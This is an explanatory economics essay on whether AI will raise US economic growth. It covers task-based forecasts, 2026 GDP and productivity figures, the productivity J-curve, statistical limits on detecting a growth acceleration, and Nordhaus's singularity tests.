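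The White House expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, AEI reports, which exceeds CBO's figure by twelve times the amount CBO allows for AI. For 2026 alone, Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters, officials predicted growth of 3 to 4 percent and suggested that the first quarter could exceed 6 percent. The officials cited investment in factories and AI data centres as a reason. CBO expected 2.2 percent for the year, and its outlook was also more pessimistic than the Federal Reserve's, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters*.

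### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu says his estimate holds as long as AI's effects are "driven by cost savings/productivity improvements at the task level". If AI mainly makes existing work cheaper, his method measures the right thing, and the disagreement is over the values of its four inputs. Better inputs will not fix the forecast if AI affects GDP in other ways.

New kinds of work are one example, because Hulten's formula weights each task by its share of today's spending, and a task that does not exist yet gets zero weight. An economist who used the formula in 1990 to forecast the effect of computer networks could have counted cheaper post and record-keeping, but not web search, because nobody was paying for it. Korinek and colleagues do let AI create new tasks in two of their scenarios, but these tasks return some income to workers without adding new products to the economy.

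These forecasts leave out AI's effect on research, which is the omission that matters most for the long-run growth rate. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate covers only the production of goods and services. They expect AI to raise the growth rate permanently if it also helps produce ideas, and they draw this as a separate line on a graph, but they do not estimate the size of the increase. The task formula cannot represent diminishing returns to research, which would determine whether the increase lasted.

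The forecasts also depend on what experts think AI can do when the forecasts are made. Acemoglu's exposure figure reflects what people expected of language models in 2023. Korinek and colleagues let AI eventually reach all cognitive work, but they exclude robots, so AI cannot do a plumber's tasks in any of their scenarios. If robots learned to do physical work, the affected share of the economy could exceed the limit in all of these calculations.

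Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots. The MIT Stone Center, whose website calculates a yearly rate from visitors' own inputs, warns that the rate does not apply beyond the period they choose. The extreme scenario shows why. If AI went on to do every cognitive task, with the same productivity gain on each as in 2030, TFP would end up about 30 percent higher than without AI, compared with 13 percent higher in 2030. Growth would then fall from 15 percent back to about 2 percent, unless AI kept improving, learned physical work or sped up research.

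## What do today's GDP and productivity figures say about AI?

Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP mostly concern the effects of using it, but in the 2026 US figures AI appears most clearly as spending on building it. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, its fastest pace in three years, while companies spent heavily on computers and software. That spending counts toward GDP even if nobody finds a profitable use for what the companies bought. Gains from using AI appear in the figures later, and some never appear at all.

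### How AI enters GDP

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data centre, paying $400 million to American builders and equipment makers and $600 million to foreign chip makers. Statisticians record $1 billion of investment as the work proceeds and subtract $600 million of imports, so GDP rises by $400 million.

Once the data centre opens, its effect on GDP depends on who pays to use it. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumer spending, and a foreign firm's payment counts as an export. An American insurer's payment adds nothing directly, because it is a cost of producing insurance. It raises GDP only if the insurer sells more insurance or if the staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Statisticians do not record that extra output as a product of AI.

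Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the company built an identical data centre every year, the first would raise GDP by $400 million, later ones would add nothing to growth, and GDP would fall by $400 million when construction stopped. GDP also doesn't subtract depreciation. If chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, the rate Epoch AI assumes for computing capacity in GATE, the $180 million this company's chips lose in their first year has no effect on GDP. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that business investment has grown at double-digit rates for three quarters in a row, and that economists think this growth could slow as investors look harder at the prices of AI companies.

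### The third quarter of 2026

On 29 October the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 3.4 percent. Four weeks later the bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised it to 4.3 percent. The table compares the two estimates, with some details from press reports. All growth rates are annual rates.

| | Advance estimate | Second estimate |
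|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Business spending on equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Sales to private domestic buyers | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Points that trade took off GDP growth | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The AI boom is easy to see in the investment figures. In the advance estimate of third-quarter US GDP, spending on information processing equipment grew by 37.4 percent, software by 9.6 percent and research and development by 7.5 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But much of the equipment came from abroad. Many of the processors and memory chips in data centres come from Asia, and manufacturers assemble a good share of the servers there or in Mexico, according to 牛 (2026) in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese news report on the second estimate.

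In the same report, equipment accounted for 8.2 of the 16.1 points of growth in business investment. Business investment is about a seventh of GDP, so equipment of all kinds added a little over 1 point to GDP growth. The rise in imports took off about 2.6 points, and falling exports took off most of the rest of the 3.2. Not all of those imports were for AI, so we can't simply subtract the import figure from the equipment figure, but AI equipment alone cannot have added much to American production. The economist James Hamilton reaches a similar view in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He calls the contribution from AI investment big but the net contribution more modest, and attributes most of the change from the previous quarter to firms adding to their inventories.

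Many commentators prefer to use sales to private domestic buyers, which leave out trade, inventories and government spending and grew by 5.8 percent. This measure is a good guide to demand from American households and firms, but it counts imported servers in full, so it overstates growth in American production during a boom that relies on imported chips.

AI also affects GDP in ways unrelated to how useful it is. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that consumer spending supplied 2.5 points of the 3.4 percent in the advance estimate. The Standard reports that richer households, whose shares had risen before a recent AI-led fall in the stock market, were the main drivers of that spending. In the other direction, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) says that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell by 3.3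 percent. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates instead. To say how much AI added to growth, an economist would have to know how much people would have spent in shops and on houses without it.

The revision from 3.4 to 4.3 percent came from a higher estimate of investment, which statisticians raised largely because they had new figures for software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Suppose firms spend $100 million on software in spring and $105 million in summer. If prices rose by 3 percent, firms bought about 2 percent more software, but if prices fell by 1 percent, they bought about 6 percent more. The revision raised growth in GDP at current prices by 0.6 percentage points and real growth by 0.9, so lower estimated prices account for about a third of the revision to real growth. AI is probably changing the cost of writing software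 faster than the cost of almost anything else, which will make software prices hard to measure accurately. The next estimate is due on 23 December.

Growth over a full year looks much more ordinary. GDP grew by about 2.3 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. The CBO had expected 2.2 percent for 2026, and Hamilton puts the average since 1947 at 3.1 percent. Growth was 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Brown gives 0.2 percent for the fourth quarter (an earlier official estimate was 0.5), then 2.5 percent and 2.2 percent for the first two quarters of 2026.

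### Output per hour

Labour productivity should be a better indicator than GDP of gains from using AI. A firm that hires more builders to put up data centres raises GDP, but not necessarily output per hour.

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming raised output at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while their employees worked 0.1 percent more hours, so productivity grew by 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it grew by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019.

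The 3.6 percent is the least informative of these numbers. Mutikani warns in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that productivity is volatile from quarter to quarter. Firms often keep their staff through a slow spring and then meet a rush of summer orders without hiring, so output per hour jumps even though nobody is working differently. Early estimates also change a lot. In August the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and by November the figure was 2.1 percent. The 3.6 percent dates from 5 November, before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of output. If hours worked stay the same, the new GDP figure would raise productivity growth by about a percentage point, partly because of the software prices.

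The comparison between business cycles deserves more weight, because it covers almost seven years. If productivity had gone on growing by 1.5 percent a year after 2019, output per hour would now be about 4.5 percent lower than it is. Generative AI could explain part of the difference, but OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, three years after the current cycle began. People's use of AI has spread quickly since then, but productivity growth has not visibly accelerated, and the latest year's 2.1 percent is no faster than the average for the cycle.

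Productivity growth in the current cycle also looks strong partly because the earlier cycle was weak. That cycle began just before the financial crisis, and its growth of 1.5 percent a year was well below the average of 2.1 percent since 1947. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate for the current cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year after finding that people had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. The revision, which left estimated output unchanged, accounts for more than a quarter of the difference between the cycles.

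Korinek and colleagues start from an estimate that people in mid-2026 used AI about 10 percent of the time on 14 percent of tasks, or 1.4 percent of all work. If AI made people 35 percent more productive at that work, as in their modest scenario, output per hour would be about 0.5 percent higher than without AI. That is about a tenth of the extra productivity since 2019. With the 123 percent gain of their extreme scenario, output per hour would be 1.7 percent higher, a little over a third of the extra productivity. This rough calculation leaves out older kinds of AI and the extra computers that firms have installed, but it suggests that most of the improvement since 2019 has other causes.

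Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, The Tribune reports. Growth models in which machines easily replace people predict a falling share. But hourly pay rose at an annual rate of only 2.9 percent in the quarter, so the surge in output would have lowered the share whatever caused the surge. A few more years of decline would be harder to explain that way.

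### The Solow paradox

Economists faced a similar puzzle with computers. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s, a mismatch that became known as the Solow paradox. The productivity surge that economists credit to computers came only in the late 1990s.

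One explanation for the delay is that computers were for a long time too small a share of firms' capital to have much effect on overall productivity. AI's effect could be too small to show up now for the same reason, if it helps with only 1.4 percent of work. Another is that computers were not much use until firms changed how they worked, as factory owners had to do to get the most from electric motors. A third is that the gains existed but statisticians measured them badly.

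### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson combined the last two explanations in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Firms that adopt a technology like AI have to retrain staff, clean up their data and redesign their procedures. This work is an investment because its benefits come later, but statisticians mostly do not count it as one, so the workers doing it are on the payroll but seem to produce nothing.

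Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and make 100 units of output. In the first year of using AI, they spend 10 of those hours reorganising the business, so they make only 90 units. The reorganisation produces something worth another 10 units, but the figures leave it out. In the second year, the staff spend all 100 hours on production and make 108 units because of the new methods. They are also using what they built the year before. If wear and forgone interest cost 30 percent of its value a year, using it costs 3 units, and the firm's full inputs are 103.

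| | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made for sale | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| Productivity when the reorganisation counts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The official figures would show productivity falling by 10 percent and then leaping by 20 percent, when in fact it was flat for a year and then rose by about 5 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, roughly in the shape of a J. So poor figures in the early years can hide real progress, and a later boom can make the technology look better than it is.

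The hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software seems to have been large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that counting it would have raised measured TFP in 2017 by 15.9 percent. They inferred its size from how much firms' stock market values exceeded the worth of their buildings and equipment. Applying this method to AI today would be risky, because share prices also reflect high hopes for AI.

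The J-curve distorts measured productivity growth only while firms are changing how much they spend on reorganisation. If they devoted 1 percent of working hours to it in 2025 and 2 percent in 2026, measured growth in 2026 would be about 1 point too low. If they devoted 2 percent in both years, reorganisation would not distort the 2026 growth figure. Such a distortion could be happening now, and it could be as large as the difference in productivity growth between the last two business cycles. But nobody has a good count of the hours spent on reorganisation. Without one, a believer in AI can blame any disappointing figure on the J-curve, and could do the same for a technology that was going to fail.

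### What GDP leaves out

GDP mostly records what people pay for, so it would miss some of AI's benefits no matter how carefully statisticians counted investment. A $20 monthly subscription adds $20 a month to consumer spending, whether the subscriber would have cancelled at $21 or paid $500. Using a free chatbot adds nothing directly, even if it saves someone an evening's work.

GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home, so it can move the wrong way when AI shifts work between the home and the market. Suppose a woman who used to pay an accountant $300 does her own tax return with a free chatbot. GDP drops by $300 at first, although she has the same tax return and $300 more to spend. When she spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other clients, GDP recovers, but it no longer includes her tax return. Conversely, if a family starts paying a company to clean its house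 with robots, GDP rises by the whole fee, although the house is no cleaner than before.

Suppose each of America's 165 million workers got $1,000 a year of value from free AI. That would be $165 billion, or about half a percent of a $34 trillion economy. If that value had built up over three years, counting it in GDP would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over that period. Free AI would have to be worth many times more, and its value would have to keep rising quickly, to hide a large acceleration in living standards.

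Earlier technologies also had benefits that GDP did not count. People listened to the radio, watched television and searched the web without paying, so the historical growth rate of 2 percent a year leaves out most of what these services were worth to them. Free AI services make today's figures less comparable with older ones only if they are worth more to people, relative to income, than earlier free services were.

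## Why is a short-run projection a poor test of a long-run claim?

Even with perfect statistics, GDP over the next few years would be a poor test of whether AI can change the long-run growth rate. Economies with very different futures can grow at almost the same pace for decades, and the early differences between them are much smaller than ordinary booms and slumps. A correct forecast of ordinary growth in 2030 would not rule out stagnation or explosive growth in 2150.

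### Three futures with the same beginning

Jones and Tonetti used their model of automation and weak links to simulate the American economy from 2020 onwards under three scenarios, which differ only in what happens to the tasks that are hardest to automate. The table shows the outcome of each scenario with the model set to match the private business sector.

| Hardest tasks | Long-run growth in income per person | Share of income going to owners of capital |
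|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do all of them | Explodes | Rises to 100% |
| People's share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Rises towards 19% a year | Stays at about 36% |
| 3 percent of all tasks always need people | Falls towards 0.5% a year | Falls to zero |

For about 75 years, nobody living in one of these economies could tell which it was. Growth creeps up in all three, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed at its starting rate. (The graph in the same draft rises slightly faster, to 2.9 percent by about 2080, and in slides from May 2026 Jones put the income gap at 15 percent.)

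A short-run projection is a poor test partly because automation is slow. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19 percent of tasks in 2023 and that firms automate about 1.7 percent of the remaining ones each year. At that pace, it would take 108 years for people's share to fall to 3 percent. Until it gets close to that level, it hardly matters whether machines will eventually learn the last few tasks. In the simulations, the two cases diverge sooner than that because automation speeds up.

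The 75-year delay also appeared in an earlier version of the estimates, which Jones and Tonetti presented in a February 2026 talk summarized in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026). They then thought that machines had improved 5 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than their later estimate of 3.6. In that version, the economy with full automation reached infinite income after about two centuries.

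Both versions use numbers from the past, though. Coey objects that the last three to five years of AI progress are important new information, and that relationships estimated on older data may no longer hold. If he is right, the futures could diverge much earlier.

Jones and Tonetti also ran the model as if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's May slides, growth in this case reaches 13 percent by 2040. A forecast for the 2030s would be a good test of this version.

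Taken literally, the simulation has already overestimated growth. It begins in 2020, and American output per hour has grown by only 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. But Jones and Tonetti meant it as an extreme case, and a believer could reply that other machines will start improving like computers only when AI is good enough to improve them. The data are evidence against the claim that this is already happening, but only weak evidence against the claim that it will.

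The same person can make a modest forecast for the next twenty years and a dramatic one for the next century. Taylor, who writes Conversable Economist, expects AI to have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, based on Jones's work. Jones himself told a Stanford reunion in May that he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

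### A rising rate looks flat at first

A much simpler economy shows the same thing without any assumptions about tasks. Suppose the growth rate g rises each year by g squared. At 2 percent, g squared is 0.0004, so in the first year growth rises by only 0.04 percentage points, from 2 to 2.04 percent. But the faster the economy grows, the faster its growth rate rises. After t years the rate is

g = 1/(50 − t)

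which has no limit as t approaches 50. Jones and Tonetti use an equation of this kind to explain their results. The version here corresponds to a value of 2 for Φ, the measure of feedback in their model, where anything above 1 means an explosion.

| Years from now | Growth rate | Income | Income if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 125 | 122 |
| 25 | 4% | 200 | 165 |
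| 40 | 10% | 500 | 223 |
| 45 | 20% | 1,000 | 246 |
| 50 | No limit | No limit | 272 |

(Growth compounds continuously in both columns.)

In the model's first ten years, growth averages 2.2 percent. An economist who had forecast a steady 2 percent would miss the level of income by about 2 percent, which most forecasters would count as a success. Halfway to the date when the model breaks down, growth is 4 percent. The American economy grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2025, just before growth almost stopped. Income takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second time and about six years the third.

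Bottlenecks can prolong the early period in which growth barely rises. For the computer-industry case, where Φ is 2.06 and growth starts at 4.2 percent, the simple equation gives an explosion after 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 23 years. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, the explosion takes about 40 years because the economy first has to automate its weak links.

Growth that will eventually level off can at first look almost the same as growth that won't. Suppose something starts at 1 percent of its maximum size and initially grows by 10 percent a year, slowing as it approaches the maximum. After ten years it is only 2 percent smaller than it would have been with no maximum, and after twenty years 6 percent smaller. After fifty years it is less than half the size it would have been.

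The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long argued about whether technological progress as a whole is exponential, as Kurzweil thinks, or follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out, as Modis thinks. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that Kurzweil thinks they disagree only about how long the curves take to level off. Modis had trouble with the timing too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 percent of people. It is now about 92 percent in the United States and still rising.

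### How long does it take to see half a point?

The examples so far have had no recessions, but real GDP growth varies from year to year. Economists measure this variation with the standard deviation, and growth falls within one standard deviation of its average in roughly two years out of three. In the official annual figures since 1948, the standard deviation of American real GDP growth is about 2.3 percentage points. Since 1985 it has been about 1.7, even with the financial crisis and the pandemic.

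Averaging over more years reduces the noise, but slowly. The uncertainty in an average over T years is the standard deviation divided by the square root of T, so it takes four times as many years to halve it. A common rule is to take a difference seriously only when it is at least twice as large as this uncertainty. That gives

years needed ≈ (2 × standard deviation ÷ difference in growth rates)²

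If annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, it takes (2 × 2 ÷ 0.5)², or 64, years of data to distinguish average growth of 2.5 percent from 2 percent. The table also uses the American figures.

| True growth rate, to be told from 2% | Years needed at 1.7 points (since 1985) | Years needed at 2 points | Years needed at 2.3 points (since 1948) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 46 | 64 | 85 |
| 3% | 12 | 16 | 21 |
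| 4% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | Less than 1 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Even these waiting times are a bit optimistic. If growth really is 2.5 percent, the measured average after 64 years is as likely to be below 2.5 percent as above it, so the difference would pass the test only half the time.

In Jones and Tonetti's private-business future, an economist in 2060 could not reliably tell from average growth over the previous forty years that growth had sped up. Income 13 percent above trend after forty years means that growth has been about 0.3 points a year faster. Annual growth has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the uncertainty in a forty-year average is 0.36 points, which is larger than the extra growth. In the simple economy that explodes after fifty years, the average would take about 27 years to stand out from the noise. Growth would by then be above 4 percent, and the explosion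 would be 23 years away.

The formula treats each year's surprise as unrelated to the last, which may overstate how hard it is to detect a change in long-run growth. American income collapsed in the Depression and then returned to its old trend line. If income always came back to within 5 percent of that line, an extra half point of annual growth would open a noticeable gap of 10 percent in about twenty years. But the line can also move for other reasons. Weak productivity growth between 2007 and 2019 left output per hour about 7 percent below its old path before generative AI arrived. In Jones's long-run figures, income per person grew nearly half a point a year faster after 1929 than before, yet he describes the whole record as steady growth of 2 percent.

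According to Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, the shifts in American productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s were hard to distinguish from temporary fluctuations while they were happening. They found that a simple rule, a Kalman filter, described how economists changed their long-run forecasts. A forecaster using this kind of rule treats each surprise as mostly noise and moves the estimate of the trend by only a small part of it.

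Suppose trend growth jumps from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and a forecaster closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year. The estimate would be 1.9 percent after five years and only 2.15 percent after ten. This caution is sensible because most surprises fade, but it also makes forecasts slow to reflect a real change. Data revisions add to the delay. In the 1990s, reports from businesses first led American central bankers to suspect that productivity was growing faster, but the published data confirmed this only after revisions.

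### Booms and quiet decades

If early growth barely differs between futures, a decade of fast or slow growth is only weak evidence for or against an explosion. Suppose an economist gives even odds to growth of 2 percent forever and to the rising path that explodes after fifty years. Growth in the first decade would average 2.0 percent on the first path and 2.2 percent on the second, but chance alone would typically move the average by about 0.7 percentage points either way.

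Even a very good or very bad decade would not come close to settling the question. Average growth of 3 percent would be only about one and a half times as likely on the rising path as on the alternative, so the economist should raise the probability of an explosion from 50 to about 60 percent. If growth averaged 1 percent, the probability should fall to about 38 percent.

A boom in AI investment is even weaker evidence about long-run growth than a strong decade is, because building data centres can raise GDP whether or not they prove profitable. Even a real gain from using AI could raise the level of GDP without permanently raising its growth rate, like the light bulb in Baily and colleagues' example.

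Electricity is the best-known example of a major technology that had little visible effect on output in its early years. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the factory built around the electric dynamo "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Someone who judged the dynamo by national output in those years would have concluded that it didn't matter much. Electricity doesn't show that every technology with a slow start will take off. Many never do, and economic historians rarely write about them.

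Knowing the technology's future would not have been enough to predict growth either. Taylor asks whether someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing was about to become would have expected growth to stay at around 2 percent, as it did.

A projection can match the data for decades and still be wrong about the long run. A curve fitted in 1960 to estimates of world population since the time of Christ went to infinity in late 2026. In 1994, 34 years after the curve was fitted, the population was slightly above it. But birth rates were falling, and the population dropped below the curve around the end of the century. When the predicted date passed last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

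Booms and quiet decades are equally weak evidence about long-run growth only while growth stays within its normal range. One year of 10 percent growth would show that something very unusual was happening, and several would refute the claim that AI could not cause rapid growth. They still would not show that the growth was permanent, because a very large, rapid one-time rise in the level of output would look the same until it ended.

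### Can anything count against the claim?

A sceptic could fairly object that this makes the believers' position impossible to refute, because if growth doesn't speed up, they can say the flat part of the curve is longer than expected.

Fisher and Severini make a similar complaint about the wider debate on AI. They think both sides rely on assumptions about the right time frame for predictions and the shape of technological progress, and give answers that are "not liable to scientific proof". One of their examples is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, who argued in 1983 that we could be more certain that runaway progress would arrive than of how it would happen. He thought the process was "not important", so it is hard to see what evidence could have changed his mind.

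The objection is right about claims with no date. No number of years of ordinary growth could refute the claim that AI will some day raise the long-run growth rate, or prove the claim that it never will. Lasting fast growth would refute the second claim, but a GDP forecast for 2030 cannot test either claim.

Claims with dates can be proven wrong, and some already have been. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the rate at which coal production was doubling, predicted that by 2025 at the latest the pace of technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Kurzweil predicts that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s, so we can check his claim within about twenty years.

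The economic predictions can be tested even sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. It also predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, which can be checked much earlier. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, and the most extreme one has growth above 15 percent in the last year before 2030. A few years of data would be enough to reject that scenario, because the gap between it and ordinary growth is many times larger than the noise in the data.

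How much should a few quiet years change someone's mind? Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the answer for an everyday version of the problem. Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 67 percent. After seven, it is 33 percent. In general, if the starting chance is L, there are n drawers, and i of them have turned out to be empty,

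new chance = L × (n − i) / (n − i × L)

The same formula applies to waiting for a prediction to come true, with years in place of drawers. Suppose two people each give their own prediction a 50% chance of being right. One predicts that growth will take off within four years, the other within fifty, and each thinks every year in the window is equally likely.

| | Within four years | Within fifty years |
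|---|---|---|
| Chance at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance after three quiet years | 20% | 48% |
| Chance of a take-off in the next year, at the start | 12.5% | 1% |
| Chance of a take-off in the next year, after three quiet years | 20% | 1.03% |

Under the four-year prediction, take-off starts with a 12.5 percent chance of happening in each year and a 50 percent chance of not happening within the window. After three years without take-off, 12.5 points remain for the fourth year and 50 for no take-off, so the probability that the prediction is right falls from 50 percent to 12.5 out of 62.5, or 20 percent. The same three years are much weaker evidence against the fifty-year prediction, because they remove only 3 of its 50 points and leave it at about 48 percent.

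In the last two rows, the chance of ever succeeding falls as the search goes on, but the chance of succeeding on the next try rises. Falk and colleagues found the same odd result with the letter. So someone who has started to doubt the four-year prediction is still right to be more alert in the fourth year than in the first.

A claim about the next fifty years becomes less likely as years pass without the predicted change. Its probability would be 33 percent after 25 such years and 17 percent after 40. Someone who thought the change was more likely to come in the later years would lower that probability more slowly at first, but more sharply towards the end.

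A believer can evade the test by renewing the prediction every year, so that growth is always about to take off within the next four years. Holding people to the original date prevents this. People can also argue about what counts as a quiet year. Because growth is noisy, the calculation makes sense only for a take-off that nobody could miss, such as growth of 10 percent. Three years of data wouldn't show whether growth had risen to 2.5 percent.

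A failed short-range prediction can also indirectly weaken a long-range one. If robots still can't do general work in 2030, growth of 30 percent by 2040 would still be possible, but we would have less reason to trust the method behind both predictions, which extends the trend in AI's performance on software to physical work. The failure would be much weaker evidence against the view that growth will speed up late in the century as research is gradually automated.

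### What short-run forecasts are good for

Most people who use GDP forecasts don't need to know about growth in 2100. A finance ministry needs to know how much tax it will collect, and a central bank needs to know how fast the economy can grow before prices start to rise. For those purposes, it makes little difference whether faster growth is permanent. If annual growth in a $34 trillion economy were half a percentage point higher for ten years and then returned to its old rate, the economy would still produce about $2 trillion a year extra in today's prices.

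Forecasts of the next few years also matter for labour policy. Karger and colleagues found that the groups they surveyed differed in the policies they favoured as well as in their predictions. Experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public supported both those and broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Choosing between these policies requires an estimate of how many people are likely to lose work by 2035, which growth theory can't provide.

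Short-run forecasts are the right test of short-run claims. If somebody predicts growth of 15 percent by 2030, an estimate built up from the tasks AI can do, the cost of doing them and the time firms need to adopt it bears directly on the prediction. Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 percentage points a year is an argument against that kind of claim. Using it against a claim about 2070 is a mistake because, as Fisher and Severini point out, he deliberately stopped at ten years and was sceptical about any longer-term forecast of how AI might affect research.

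## What evidence could settle the question sooner?

If GDP growth can look ordinary for decades before an acceleration, it makes sense to watch quantities that growth models suggest would change earlier. As machines take over more work, owners of capital should receive a larger share of national income, and firms should own more computers and software. People who expect to be much richer would probably save less, which would raise interest rates. AI should also speed up AI research before it speeds up most other things.

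### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy was stagnating, growing steadily or accelerating. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) starts from a version of Solow's model in which capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth looks unremarkable for decades, then rises steeply after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, the rate he counts as a singularity, when about 80 percent of income goes to owners of capital.

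He derived six signs of such an economy and looked for them in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, too imprecise to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
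| Capital grows ever faster than output | Capital fell slowly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though computer equipment's share had recently fallen | Positive |
| Unmeasured progress in computing raises productivity in other industries | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus then extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that capital's share of income would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years, and that information capital would need more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity "is not near", and kept that conclusion in the journal version, Nordhaus (2021).

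He also checked whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more of their income on the goods that were getting cheaper fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they tended to do the opposite, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is a mild case of the weak-links pattern.

These results are good evidence that the American economy was not close to a singularity in 2015, but much weaker evidence about 2050, because extending a trend assumes that machines will keep replacing people at the same pace. The rise in capital's share may not come from automation, since Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement errors could explain part of it.

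An economy could also fail the first test while heading for a singularity. In *Data-Driven Automation*, tasks remain hard to substitute for one another, but firms collect data as they produce, and the data make machines so productive that they eventually replace people task by task. An economist who measured the elasticity in the early decades would find a value below 1 and wrongly rule out a singularity.

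### The scoreboard in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revives three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital. The lab dropped the elasticity and unmeasured productivity because they are hard to track. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, while the lab expects it to fall if growth comes mainly from machines, since each unit of capital would eventually produce more.

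The lab added other indicators, for a total of twelve. It uses data from about 1997 to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator would normally vary. It calls a reading above the 80th percentile of that range mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one above the 95th percentile strong evidence.

| Rating, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business capital |
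| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's full share of spending on electronics; the highest such share in any industry |

By chance alone, two or three of the twelve indicators would be above the 80th percentile, and six are. But three of the six measure closely related kinds of capital, and the lab's method gives higher ratings to indicators that were already rising. It compares each indicator with its trend level in 2010, so capital's share rates highly partly because it continued a rise that began long before chatbots.

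The two measures of capital's full share are the most useful for the long-run question. When someone buys a laptop, part of the price pays workers at the factory, at its suppliers and at the mines that supplied them. The rest goes to owners of capital along the chain. If machines could make more machines without human help, capital's share would reach 100 percent. Chip and robot makers could reach that point while people still did most other jobs, so this measure could rise well before GDP growth did. In electronics, it is flat or falling slightly.

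The lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, is more optimistic than its ratings. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He thinks firms are starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, but he wants to see several more periods of strong growth before he calls it a trend.

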